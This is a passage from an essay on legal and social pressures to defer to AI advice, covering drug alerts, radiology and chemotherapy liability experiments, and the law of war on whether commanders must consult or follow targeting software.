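*Why Are We Using Electronic Fetal Monitoring?* treats fear of malpractice suits as one of several reasons for using electronic monitoring, and notes that nobody knows how switching to intermittent listening would affect claims. Listening also takes a lot of staff time. The guidelines that Alfirevic and colleagues cite call for a full minute of listening at least four times an hour early in labour and at least twelve times an hour in the second stage. In Britain, the official criteria for continuous monitoring cover about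 60 per cent of women in labour, so a doctor there who uses it may simply be following medical guidance.

New Zealand offers a rough comparison because it largely replaced personal injury lawsuits with a no-fault compensation scheme in the 1970s. Hospitals there still use fetal monitoring liberally, according to *Clinician Identification of Birth Asphyxia Using Intrapartum Cardiotocography*, so damages claims cannot fully explain the practice. New Zealand doctors do still face complaints and disciplinary proceedings. Officers similarly rarely have to fear a civil suit but do have to fear an inquiry.

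Fear of lawsuits probably contributes to the use of monitors, but none of these papers measures by how much. The extra caesareans in the trials are not a measure of it either, because women in both groups gave birth under the same law. The difference reflects what staff did once they had a trace in front of them. Knowing that the trace would stay on file may have made them more cautious.

The monitor has also proved unreliable as protection for doctors. Lawyers for injured children use the trace to argue that the doctor should have operated sooner, and Sartwelle told The New Republic (*Most Common Childbirth Practice in U.S. Is Unnecessary & Dangerous*) that obstetricians rely for protection on the same monitor that plaintiffs use against them. An obstetrician who waits despite a worrying trace may face an enormous claim if the baby is born brain-damaged, whereas one who operates without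 need usually delivers a healthy baby, and the mother will find it hard to prove that the operation was unnecessary.

In the terms used for commanders, the wrong-override penalty is far larger than the wrong-deferral penalty. Of the three histories, this one most resembles the reversal, but it lacks the first step in the chain because the machine did not make fewer mistakes than people. A permanent record and one conspicuous kind of harm were enough to create the pressure to defer.

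### Drug-interaction alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, hospital software compares it with the patient's other drugs and displays a warning if the combination may be dangerous. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the warning, often after selecting a reason from a list. The software usually records the choice.

Doctors routinely dismiss these warnings. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts, which include warnings about allergies and doses. The range is wide because hospitals set up their software differently and studies counted different kinds of alert. The review also found that many overrides were justified. A warning may be correct in general but irrelevant to a patient who has taken both drugs for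 years, or whose doctor already plans to monitor her blood.

When there are too many warnings, doctors start to dismiss the important ones too, which researchers call alert fatigue. Suppose a doctor sees 100 alerts in a week and five of them matter. If she gives each alert 30 seconds, she spends 50 minutes to find those five. If she dismisses them all by reflex, she is right 95 times, and so she learns to do the same next week.

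Fear of liability seems to have affected those who supply the alerts more than the doctors who dismiss them. Kesselheim and colleagues argued in *Health Affairs* in 2011 that fear of malpractice claims discourages software vendors and hospitals from removing low-value warnings. If a patient suffers a reaction, the hospital has to defend its decision if it had turned off the relevant warning, but if it had left the warning on, the doctor has to explain why she ignored it. Each institution protects itself by adding warnings, which makes every warning easier to ignore.

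The log clearly helps a patient's lawyer, since it can record the text of the warning, the time, and the doctor's stated reason for dismissing it. Even so, reported court decisions that turn on an overridden interaction alert appear to be rare. That is weak evidence that doctors are safe from liability, because most malpractice claims end in private settlements or never reach a published ruling. But a doctor who is sued has a good defence where custom counts in her favour, because an expert can testify that competent colleagues dismiss the same warning every day.

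### Which history a military system would repeat

The three technologies differ in more than their accuracy.

| | Collision alerts | Fetal monitoring | Drug-interaction alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record at its task | Strong | Fewer seizures, no clear effect on deaths or cerebral palsy | Often correct but irrelevant to the patient |
| Cost of heeding a false alarm | A brief climb or descent | An unnecessary operation | A change of drug, or time spent checking |
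| Written rule | Follow, with narrow exceptions | Guidance on whom to monitor and how to read the trace | Usually left to the doctor |
| Time to decide | Seconds | Often minutes or longer | Usually ample, but with constant interruptions |
| Who can see an override | The airline, from flight data | Anyone who later reads the trace | The hospital, and a lawyer who obtains the log |
| Result | Heeding is compulsory | Staff feel pressure to monitor and to act on the trace | Overriding is normal |

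It would be hard for a targeting system to match the record of collision alerts. TCAS performs a narrow calculation about aircraft that report their own altitude, and it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, whereas a targeting system has to deal with an enemy who tries to avoid detection. A planning system has the further problem, as Simpson pointed out, that nobody learns how a rejected plan would have turned out. Warnings about a force's own units are closest to the aviation case. Software that warns of friendly troops inside a bomb's blast area can use the positions those troops report, and heeding the warning may cause no more than a short delay.

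Planning systems could, however, give coordinated instructions to more than one party, which is what made the Tupolev crew's decision fatal. Suppose a system sends one company along the northern road and has the artillery shell the southern one. A company commander who takes the southern road because she thinks it is safer puts her soldiers under their own side's fire, even if she is right about the enemy. The more closely a system coordinates several units, the easier it is to call a local override dangerous in itself. If she had half an hour, though, she could tell the artillery about the change, whereas the Tupolev crew had no time to tell the Boeing's crew.

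Armed forces can settle the written rule more easily than civil aviation can, because a commander can order subordinates to follow a system without consulting other governments. Until someone issues such an order, an officer may have contradictory instructions, as the Tupolev crew did, with one document saying to use her judgment and another saying to trust the system. The Überlingen investigators treated the contradiction as a fault of the institutions that wrote the rules. Under German law, their only task was to prevent future accidents, and they had no power to assign blame. A court-martial, which decides whether a person is guilty, might be less forgiving of an officer who followed the wrong document.

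The officer at 02:47 had ninety seconds, longer than a pilot gets but still too short to investigate much. People were partly responsible for her short deadline, since intelligence staff had studied the target for sixteen hours before anyone asked her to decide. An officer can also sometimes let a strike opportunity pass and wait for another, but a pilot on a collision course cannot ask for more time. An air-defence crew facing an incoming missile is in a situation much closer to the pilot's, so a strict rule to follow the machine is easier to defend there.

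Military software could easily record every override, but the effect of the log would depend on how many recommendations officers receive and how many they reject. If a system produces hundreds a day and officers reject half of them, an investigator will struggle to present one rejection as unusual, just as a patient's lawyer would with an overridden drug alert. If officers reject only one recommendation in a thousand, each rejection will stand out.

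Warnings of enemy attack would combine several of the conditions that put pressure on obstetricians. If a commander dismisses a warning and a missile then kills soldiers in a barracks, investigators can point to the deaths, a log entry and a precaution she could have taken. If she sends everyone to the shelters and nothing happens, the unit loses a night's sleep or a day's work, and probably nobody opens an inquiry. She would have good reason to heed such warnings even if most of them were false.

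## How people judge a professional who rejected AI advice

Few courts have ruled on a doctor who overrode an AI, so researchers have invented cases and asked people to judge them. They write a short story about a doctor, an AI system and an injured patient, then randomly assign participants to read versions that differ in one or two details. If one group blames the doctor more, those details are probably the reason. Participants have generally judged doctors more harshly for wrongly rejecting an AI's advice than for wrongly accepting it. The size of the difference depends on what the AI recommended and what participants know about its errors.

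### A chemotherapy dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, describe an experiment they ran on American adults in March 2020. They analysed answers from 1,356 people after excluding about a third of participants, nearly all for failing comprehension questions about the case.

Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted a system called Oncology-AI. The hospital used the system routinely, and the system had all the necessary regulatory approvals. It recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 milligrams. The doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation, which made four versions of the story. The treatment harmed the patient in all four. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could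 have made the same decision in similar circumstances, with higher ratings implying less liability.

Tobia and colleagues compared the answers with four models of how people might judge the doctor:

- Follow the AI: people blame doctors who reject its advice, whatever the dose.
- Follow standard care: people blame doctors who give the unusual dose, whatever the AI recommended.
- Follow both: each factor counts, so the doctor who accepts a standard recommendation does best and the doctor who rejects one does worst.
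- Discretion: people leave the choice to the doctor, and all four ratings are about the same.

Price and colleagues' account of current law matches the standard-care model, while Froomkin and colleagues expect courts to move towards the model in which doctors follow the AI.

The results fitted the model in which both factors count. The doctor's mean rating was 5.77 for accepting standard advice, 5.09 for accepting nonstandard advice, 4.55 for rejecting nonstandard advice, and 3.87 for rejecting standard advice.

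Of the two doctors who gave 900 milligrams and harmed the patient, the one who followed the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher than the one who rejected it. The gap was the same between the two doctors who gave 4,500 milligrams. Giving the standard dose raised a doctor's score by only 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor followed the AI. These participants therefore gave the AI's recommendation nearly twice as much weight as the custom of the profession.

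Tobia and colleagues checked whether the average combined two groups, one that cared only about the AI and one that cared only about standard care. Two such groups would have produced ratings bunched at both ends of the scale whenever the AI recommended the unusual dose, but the ratings formed a single cluster. When asked directly, 77 per cent of participants rated both factors at or above the middle of the importance scale.

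Excluding so many people could have distorted the comparison. The final sample had 761 people who read about a doctor accepting advice and 595 who read about a doctor rejecting it. If the groups started out about equal, readers of the rejection stories failed the checks more often, and those who remained may have differed from the people in the other group. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern when they included everyone, so the exclusions probably don't explain it.

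### The same case in the United States and Germany

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians at German university hospitals. German judges rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts, so physicians there often decide in practice whether a colleague was negligent.

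| Mean rating, 1 to 7 | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The published text gives the physicians' rating for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. This is evidently a misprint for 6.07, which fits the confidence intervals in the article.

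People in all three new samples again thought worse of the doctor who rejected standard advice than of the one who accepted it, but the difference among Americans fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, people in each sample judged acceptance and rejection similarly.

Tacconelli and colleagues regard the American result as a successful replication, and the four ratings do come in the same order. But both effects were much smaller than three years earlier. The AI's support made a difference of 0.42 points, down from 1.22, and giving the standard dose made a difference of 0.29 points, down from 0.68. Something that weakened both effects, such as less attentive participants or a change in the wording of the question, would explain the figures at least as well as Americans becoming less impressed by AI.

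The finding that people judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice alike is also less firm than it sounds. Tacconelli and colleagues treated ratings as equivalent if they could rule out a difference of half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points here. That margin is wider than the 0.71-point gap they count as a real difference when the advice was standard. The data for American adults suggest a tighter limit, with accepting nonstandard advice raising ratings by at most about a third of a point. For the physicians, the increase could be as large as two-thirds of a point.

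Of these groups, the physicians are the closest to officers judging another officer. They were more lenient overall, and their lowest rating for any of the four doctors, 5.31, was higher than any the German public gave. But they still rated a doctor who rejected standard AI advice 0.72 points lower than one who followed it, almost exactly the same difference as among the Americans.

If boards of inquiry judged officers the same way, officers would feel the most pressure to defer when the AI's recommendation matched doctrine, and much less when it was surprising. Simpson's argument for a duty to comply is mainly about surprising recommendations, and the newer data give little reason to think people would punish a commander for refusing one.

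A low rating also falls short of a finding of liability. Only one of the 16 means in the table is below 4, the middle of the scale. On average, participants leaned towards thinking that a reasonable doctor could have made almost any of these decisions, even though the patient was harmed.

### Radiologists who miss what the software found

The chemotherapy experiments had no version without an AI, so they can't show whether accepting advice protects a doctor or rejecting it exposes her to liability. Either would produce the same gap between doctors who accepted advice and doctors who rejected it. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues included a version without an AI in their 2025 *NEJM AI* study of radiologists.

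According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who missed a cancer. The patient or the family was suing. Participants judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. Some read that an AI had flagged the abnormality, and others read that the AI had missed it too. Some also learned how often the AI was wrong.

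| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, about 17 fewer people in every 100 supported a radiologist who overrode a correct AI warning than supported one who worked without AI. About six more in every 100 supported her when the AI had made the same mistake, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in support between overriding the AI and agreeing with it therefore came mainly from a penalty for overriding, and hardly at all from protection for agreeing. Price and colleagues had predicted that the protection would come before the penalty.

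Bernstein's explanation is that people overestimate the technology, often falling into "a trap of thinking that AI is magic" (*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Brown University, 2025). The results from the groups told the AI's error rates support him. When people read that the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9 per cent sided with the patient, but only 48.8 per cent did so when they also read that half of its alarms were false. In the cancer case, the same information lowered the figure by less than six points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

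This remedy depends on a high share of false alarms. Half of the alarms were false in the study, and no participant read about a system whose alarms were nearly always right. Telling a court about such a system might well make things worse for the person who overrode it. However, an accurate system searching for a few fighters among many civilians could have just as high a share of false alarms, as happens in breast screening, and an officer who overrode it could cite that figure in her defence.

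Radiologists whose AI had missed the abnormality also benefited when participants learned that only 1 per cent of the scans the AI passed as clear contained a bleed or a cancer, perhaps because a case missed by such a reliable system looks difficult. Among participants who knew an error rate, the radiologist who overrode a correct warning still did worse than the one whose AI had also missed the abnormality, by about 15 points in the brain-bleed case and 17 in the cancer case. Each group learned only one of the two rates, so the experiment did not test what would happen if lawyers brought up both, as they could in a real trial.

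All of these radiologists were in court for missing something, and none for accepting a false alarm and sending a healthy patient for more tests. In *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird told Penn State that fear of disagreeing with AI exposes patients to extra scans and anxiety. Like an obstetrician with a worrying heart-rate trace, a radiologist who thinks an alarm is false risks far more by dismissing it than by acting on it.

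The same team published a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed, after which the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, having already seen the AI's result. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the result. After the single reading, 75 per cent of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 53 per cent (74 of 140) after the double reading.

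The radiologist made the same mistake both times, so participants were responding to how she reached her decision. It isn't clear which part of the procedure helped her. She may have seemed more careful because she looked twice, or more independent because she formed a view before the AI could influence it. An officer with ninety seconds would have little time to look twice or to form an independent view first.

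### What the experiments leave out

In a real trial over the chemotherapy dose, jurors would probably hear one expert defend following the AI and another attack it, and Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that this could change the result. Jurors also discuss the case before they vote, while the study's participants answered alone, online, after reading a short text.

Group decisions might enlarge the effect. Suppose a three-member panel decides by majority vote without discussion, and each member is as likely to side with the patient as the participants in the brain-bleed study were. The panel would have a 59 per cent chance of finding against a radiologist who worked without AI, and an 82 per cent chance of finding against one who overrode a correct warning. The gap would be 23 points, compared with 17 for individuals. Discussion could narrow it, for example if one member knew how often such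 warnings were false.

The researchers also stipulated that the patient was harmed, but a doctor choosing a treatment has to consider how likely harm is as well as how people will judge her if it happens. Tobia and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is extremely confident that the AI's standard advice is wrong. She may be safer rejecting it because she then expects no injury and no lawsuit, even though people would judge her more harshly if she were wrong.

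Harm always followed the doctor's decision, so the AI's advice was right whenever the doctor rejected it and wrong whenever the doctor accepted it. This is the correct set-up for comparing a wrong override with a wrong deferral, but it also let participants see clearly which choice was better, which investigators of a military decision often can't do.

The experiments also do not distinguish deferral from agreement. Participants knew the doctor had accepted the advice, but the four versions did not vary whether she privately doubted it. A doctor who admitted in court that she gave a dose she suspected was wrong might look worse than one who overrode the machine in good faith.

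The penalty may also not be specific to AI. None of these studies tested the same advice from a human colleague. People might judge a radiologist just as harshly for dismissing a correct warning from a second radiologist. If so, AI would change how often professionals receive advice they can be blamed for rejecting, but not how people judge them for rejecting it.

Results from outside medicine give the reversal less support. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether officials rely too much on algorithms because they fear punishment for departing from them. Their two experiments about judges who use algorithmic advice, run on three representative American samples, found no support for the pattern of blame they had hypothesised. The difference from the medical results may arise partly because people strongly disagree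 about the right answer in the cases judges decide, whereas a missed brain bleed is plainly an error.

Nobody knows whether the penalty will grow as AI improves. Tobia and colleagues expect the incentive to accept advice to strengthen as AI becomes more common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what is usual. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports interviews about software that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Patients expected to become less tolerant of errors as they came to trust the system. But some radiologists who were wary of disagreeing with the software at first soon felt comfortable overriding it. The smaller gap among Americans in 2023 also does not fit a steadily growing penalty, although two experiments are too few to establish a trend.

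### From jurors to boards of officers

Participants in the chemotherapy experiments answered almost the same question as in the reasonable commander test, but about a physician instead of a commander. This is a reason to take the results seriously for armed forces, but the people who would apply the test to an officer are very different from the participants and have different things at stake.

Members of a military board may want stronger evidence than jurors do before finding against a professional. A juror who sides with a patient compensates an injured person, usually at an insurer's expense, while a board that finds against an officer may end her career and compensates nobody. But board members also belong to the armed force that approved the system, so they may be reluctant to conclude that the officer was right to ignore its advice.

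Officers may also be better than the public at disregarding how a decision turned out, as the law of war requires investigators to do. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether people can do this. One of their cases was based on a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan. German forces requested the strike against two stolen fuel trucks, and it killed up to 142 people, most of them civilians. Some participants read that civilians had died and others read that none had, with the other facts unchanged.

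*How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) reports that every group of participants was more inclined to call the attack unlawful after reading that civilians had died. The outcome affected Australian officers less, and Israeli students with combat experience least of all. If people judge doctors who overrode an AI harshly partly because of hindsight, a board of experienced officers might judge a commander who did the same less harshly.

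But when an override goes wrong, the board learns both that people died and that the AI's recommendation was right. Experienced officers can apparently discount the deaths to some extent when they judge the decision. Broude and Levy's experiment varied only the outcome, so it cannot show whether experience helps anyone set aside the knowledge that the AI was right.

Boards may also disagree among themselves. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how officers and academic experts apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Both groups understood the rule in the abstract but did not agree on particular cases. The German physicians, by contrast, had a standard dose to refer to. A board without a comparable standard might give extra weight to the only precise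 figure in the file, the machine's confidence of 0.94. This is speculation, but an experiment could test it.

### What a military experiment would have to vary

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) come close to the military question in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*. They measured how much the American public blames drone operators when a mistake kills civilians, varying how the human and the machine shared control. To test the reversal, researchers would instead have to vary whether the operator followed the machine's advice, and ask officers to judge the operator.

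Researchers could keep the structure of the chemotherapy case. The system recommends either striking or holding fire, and the officer then chooses one. Civilians die if she strikes, and if she holds fire, the target escapes and later kills soldiers. Participants would judge two officers who killed the same number of civilians, one following the system's advice and one going against it, and two officers who let the same target go, split the same way. The results would show whether a board is harder on an officer who attacks despite a warning than on one who refuses a recommended strike, as the difference in evidence suggests.

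Some versions should leave out what happened to the target, because investigators often don't know. Others should have a staff officer give the same advice as the machine, to test whether the penalty is specific to AI. The machine's record should range from poor to excellent, since the argument depends on the machine being better than the officer who overrides it. The researchers could also vary how long that officer had to decide and whether she recorded a reason.

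The cases would have to be difficult enough that either choice is defensible. For *Split-Second Decisions*, an experiment on time pressure and AI assistance, five expert officers first rated 128 situations that differed in the importance of the target, the danger to civilians and the likely losses among allied troops. Researchers could use ratings like these to discard cases in which nearly every officer would make the same choice.

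Participants should also choose a consequence, such as no action, a reprimand, a poor performance report or removal from command. A reasonableness rating can't show whether a board that thought slightly less of an officer would act on that opinion.

Recruiting enough officers would be difficult. Combining the four basic stories with three kinds of adviser (a strong system, a weak one and a staff officer) already makes 12 versions. With 130 people per version, about as many as in the brain-bleed study, researchers would need 1,560 officers. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues had 234, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Each officer could judge several cases instead, but after two or three she might guess what the researchers were testing and start giving the answers she thought a fair-minded officer should give.

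## Whether the law of war could require commanders to follow a better machine

A board judging an officer over a strike would first ask whether she had followed the law of war. The main rules for attackers are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Australia, whose officer had to decide at 02:47, has ratified the protocol. The United States has not, but Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, regards the article's rules on precautions in attack as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty.

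The article predates military AI by decades. Whether it could require a commander to follow a machine depends on how lawyers interpret words such as "feasible" and "excessive" and how much room for error they allow her.

### The reasonable commander test

The law of war does not punish commanders just for being wrong. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops devastate much of northern Norway as they retreated, because he believed that Soviet forces were close behind. The Soviets did not pursue them, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because the danger had looked real enough to him at the time.

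Later judges have asked whether the commander's view was reasonable as well as honest. The judges who convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003 considered what a reasonably well-informed person in his position could have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her". *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions. Competent commanders often disagree. If six out of ten would strike and four would hold fire, a reasonable commander could have done either.

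Under the test, a machine's output is part of the information available to the commander. If software had shown Rendulic no Soviet column within 100 kilometres, and had been right every night that month, a tribunal would have found it much harder to call his belief reasonable. But a reasonable commander would also consider how often the software failed and what her scouts had seen. A good machine therefore makes some decisions harder to defend, though the commander may still have more than one defensible choice.

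### What Article 57 requires of an attacker

Article 57 begins with a duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations, including those in which nobody fires a shot. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by international experts of how the law applies to cyber operations, concludes in a passage Jensen quotes that nobody planning or carrying out an operation may ever ignore its effects on civilians. If a headquarters has a live map that shows fairly accurately where refugees are moving, an officer who sends tanks down a road without checking the map would struggle to show that she took constant care.

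Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Britain declared when it ratified the protocol that "feasible" means practicable in all the circumstances, including military ones. An accurate system makes more checks practicable. If it can compare a building with last week's drone footage in five seconds, an officer who skipped the comparison could hardly argue that there was no time for it.

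Attackers must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Suppose a system estimates that either of two bombs would destroy the target, but that the larger would kill six civilians and the smaller would kill one. If the aircraft is carrying both, an officer who chooses the larger bomb needs a reason, such as evidence that the smaller one would not get through the roof.

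The rule of proportionality still applies after the attacker has taken these precautions, and only a concrete and direct military advantage can be weighed against the harm to civilians. If it becomes apparent before the weapon is released that this harm would be excessive, or that the target is not military, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. A system that kept watching the target after the officer approved the strike could alert her in time to stop it.

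Another rule applies when a commander can choose between targets. If destroying any one of three bridges would cut the same supply road, she must choose the bridge whose destruction is likely to endanger civilians least. Jensen thinks this rule strongly favours using autonomous systems, which can watch several targets for longer than people can. A machine's answer could also come closest to binding a commander under this rule, because once she has decided that the bridges are equally useful to destroy, she only has to compare the danger to civilians at each one, without weighing it against anything else.

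These duties apply to everyone who plans or decides on an attack, including junior officers in close combat. At the conference that drafted the protocol, the Swiss delegation objected that the wording could burden junior officers with responsibilities that belonged to their superiors. Most delegations still wanted the broad wording. A 1987 commentary on the protocol adds that the high command must train junior officers to act correctly in these situations.

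Officers already rely on checks that other people have made. Jensen repeats the researcher Merel Ekelhof's example of a fighter pilot who has to bomb a position he cannot see because of bad weather. The pilot trusts the staff who approved the target and the computers that guide the bomb, and does not gather intelligence or do legal analysis himself. The Tallinn experts similarly held that someone who launches a cyber attack on a target others have chosen need only make the checks that are feasible for him, but must act on any information that suggests the target is protected.

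If the same reasoning applies to an AI's recommendations, an officer with no grounds for doubt may often rely on them. The officer at 02:47 has grounds for doubt because the target's movements look to her like a family's routine, so she could not claim in her defense that nothing had come to her attention.

### The precedent of precision-guided bombs

Lawyers have already argued about whether a force that owns a more accurate technology must use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, fewer than one in ten of the bombs the American-led coalition dropped were guided, and Human Rights Watch criticised the use of unguided bombs in populated areas. In NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, about a third were guided. Stuart Belt argued in the *Naval Law Review* in 2000 that a customary rule had emerged requiring the use of precision weapons in urban areas.

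Most lawyers who considered the question, including the American scholar Michael Schmitt, rejected a general duty to use guided bombs. They pointed out that precautions need only be feasible, and that a commander with few guided bombs may reasonably save them for targets where accuracy matters more. An unguided bomb dropped on a tank in an empty desert endangers no civilians. A general duty would also have burdened rich forces more than poor ones, although the law of war is supposed to bind both sides equally. A common practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe they have to. Air forces had a military reason to prefer bombs that hit their targets, so their use of guided bombs did not by itself show that they felt legally bound to use them.

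In 2009, experts convened by a Harvard research programme completed a manual on air and missile warfare. They found no specific obligation to use precision-guided weapons, but accepted that an attacker may sometimes be unable to meet its duties to civilians without them. For example, if a military radio mast stands beside a full hospital and only a guided bomb could hit the mast without hitting the hospital, the attacker must either use a guided bomb or not attack the mast.

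By analogy with guided bombs, commanders would have no general duty to use targeting software, but would have to consult it when civilians were at risk and it was ready to use. In one respect the case for this duty is stronger than it was for bombs. The main practical reason for excusing commanders from using guided bombs is that supplies are limited and they may need them later, whereas consulting software uses up little except time.

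The analogy to guided bombs is much less helpful for deciding whether a commander must follow the software's advice. An officer who drops a guided bomb chooses the target herself, and the guidance only helps her hit it, so there is no advice for her to follow or override.

### An analysis that a machine could perform

Jensen's article is about autonomous weapons, but his reasoning is also relevant to decision support. He goes through Article 57 clause by clause and concludes that it prescribes an analysis without requiring a human to perform it. He thinks machines may one day perform that analysis at least as well as people. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the law of war but should not be "an end in itself".

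Jensen concludes that the legal standard for weapons using machine learning should be the "best application possible", rather than the best application humanly possible. This standard could support an argument that commanders must obey such a machine. If it applied the rules more accurately than any officer, an officer who replaced its analysis with her own would usually be giving civilians less than the best application possible. Jensen does not make this argument himself, and he insists that states review each system rigorously before using it and as it continues to learn.

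One objection is that Jensen is proposing a standard, while Article 57 currently requires only what is feasible. His standard also fits badly with the reasonable commander test, which allows for several defensible decisions, because demanding the best possible decision would usually leave only one.

Masahiro Kurosaki, a scholar whom Jensen cites, would answer that the test is a product of history. In his view, proportionality developed through commanders' judgment but does not depend on it, so lawyers could adapt the standard to machines. Governments are divided. As Jensen acknowledges, Greece and Germany hold that the law already requires some human control over the selection of targets, while Ney said that the treaties do not seek human control for its own sake.

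Even under Jensen's standard, an officer and a machine working together might apply the law best, as people and machines together produced the most accurate diagnoses in the study of written medical cases. If the same were true of targeting, requiring officers to follow the machine would make the analysis worse.

### Why Dorsey and the Red Cross want people to decide

Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, focuses on proportionality. She argues that a commander has to judge each attack in its context, and that no calculation can replace this judgment because it is moral and legal as well as factual. Her main example of the wrong approach is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a commander may approve a strike without asking a superior. The United States and some of its allies have used such values.

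Suppose the cut-off is ten expected civilian deaths. A commander could approve a strike to kill one lookout without asking a superior, even if it was expected to kill nine civilians, which is plainly excessive. She would have to ask about a strike expected to kill 11 civilians that would stop rockets from hitting a crowded city, although that strike might well be lawful. The cut-off was meant only to settle who decides, and the Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018. Dorsey worries that commanders start to treat any figure below the limit as acceptable, and expects an AI's casualty estimate to have a similar effect because people tend to stay close to the first number they see.

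The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of war, takes the position in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that humans must make all legal determinations, including whether a person or object is a lawful target. They may use software to help them, but they must assess information from all available sources. An officer who relies on one system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy that obligation.

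The ICRC also wants users to be able to understand a system's outputs, challenge them and disregard them where appropriate. This takes time, and the ICRC notes that slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. If a target will probably stay in place until morning, waiting is a feasible precaution, and a ninety-second deadline does not justify skipping checks.

Neither Dorsey nor the ICRC shows that people make these judgments well, and the officers and experts whom Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested disagreed about particular cases. That disagreement weakens the case for trusting human judgment, but it also makes it hard to show that a machine's judgment is better, because researchers need cases with agreed answers to measure a system's accuracy. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that anyone could label such cases precisely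 enough to train a system, because the legal terms may be vague by design.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Jensen's argument is stronger when a system answers a question of fact, such as whether a building is a school. Investigators can often establish the answer later, so a force can compare the system's record with that of its human analysts. If the system is right more often, an officer has good reason to prefer its answer to her own impression.

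Inspecting the site afterward could not settle whether killing four civilians to destroy a fuel depot would be excessive. A system might accurately predict how most military lawyers would answer that question, and a commander might want to know their answer. But the accuracy of the prediction would not show that the answer was right, because the lawyers could be wrong.

Many targeting questions combine fact and judgment. A school can become a lawful target if enemy soldiers are using it and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Whether soldiers are there is a question of fact. The advantage depends partly on what the commander intends to do next, and the system may not have that information.

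A single score can hide how many questions the system has answered. The 0.94 on the officer's screen might be the system's confidence that it has identified the right man. To strike his house, she also needs to know whether he is inside and whether anyone else is. If the system has 0.94 confidence in each of the three answers, those figures are accurate, and its errors are independent, the chance that all three answers are right is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.83. Even if they are all right, she still has to decide whether killing him is worth any risk to the neighbours. The ICRC warns that a complex system can merge several analyses into one output, leaving the user only to approve or reject it.

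### From consulting to following

The case for a duty to consult the system is strong, because an officer who must do everything feasible to verify a target cannot easily justify ignoring an accurate system that is already running. Even the ICRC, which is wary of these systems, holds that commanders must assess all available information.

This duty does not imply a duty to follow the system, and in one respect the two conflict. An officer who must assess all her sources must be free to conclude that a patrol's report outweighs the system's output. If the law bound her to that output, her assessment would be pointless.

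Consulting the system could, however, oblige a commander to have grounds for disagreeing with it. Suppose that 490 of the last 500 buildings a system identified as schools were schools, and an officer wants to bomb the next building it identifies as one. Her impression that it looks like a warehouse would be a poor reason, but a patrol's report that the pupils left in March and that soldiers fired mortars from the yard that morning would be a much better one.

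A commander needs a different kind of reason to override the system on a question of value than on a question of fact. If the system rates an expected 15 civilian deaths as proportionate, she can reject that rating without finding an error in its data. But she still has to judge in good faith what the attack would achieve and what harm it would do.

### Striking despite a warning and declining to strike

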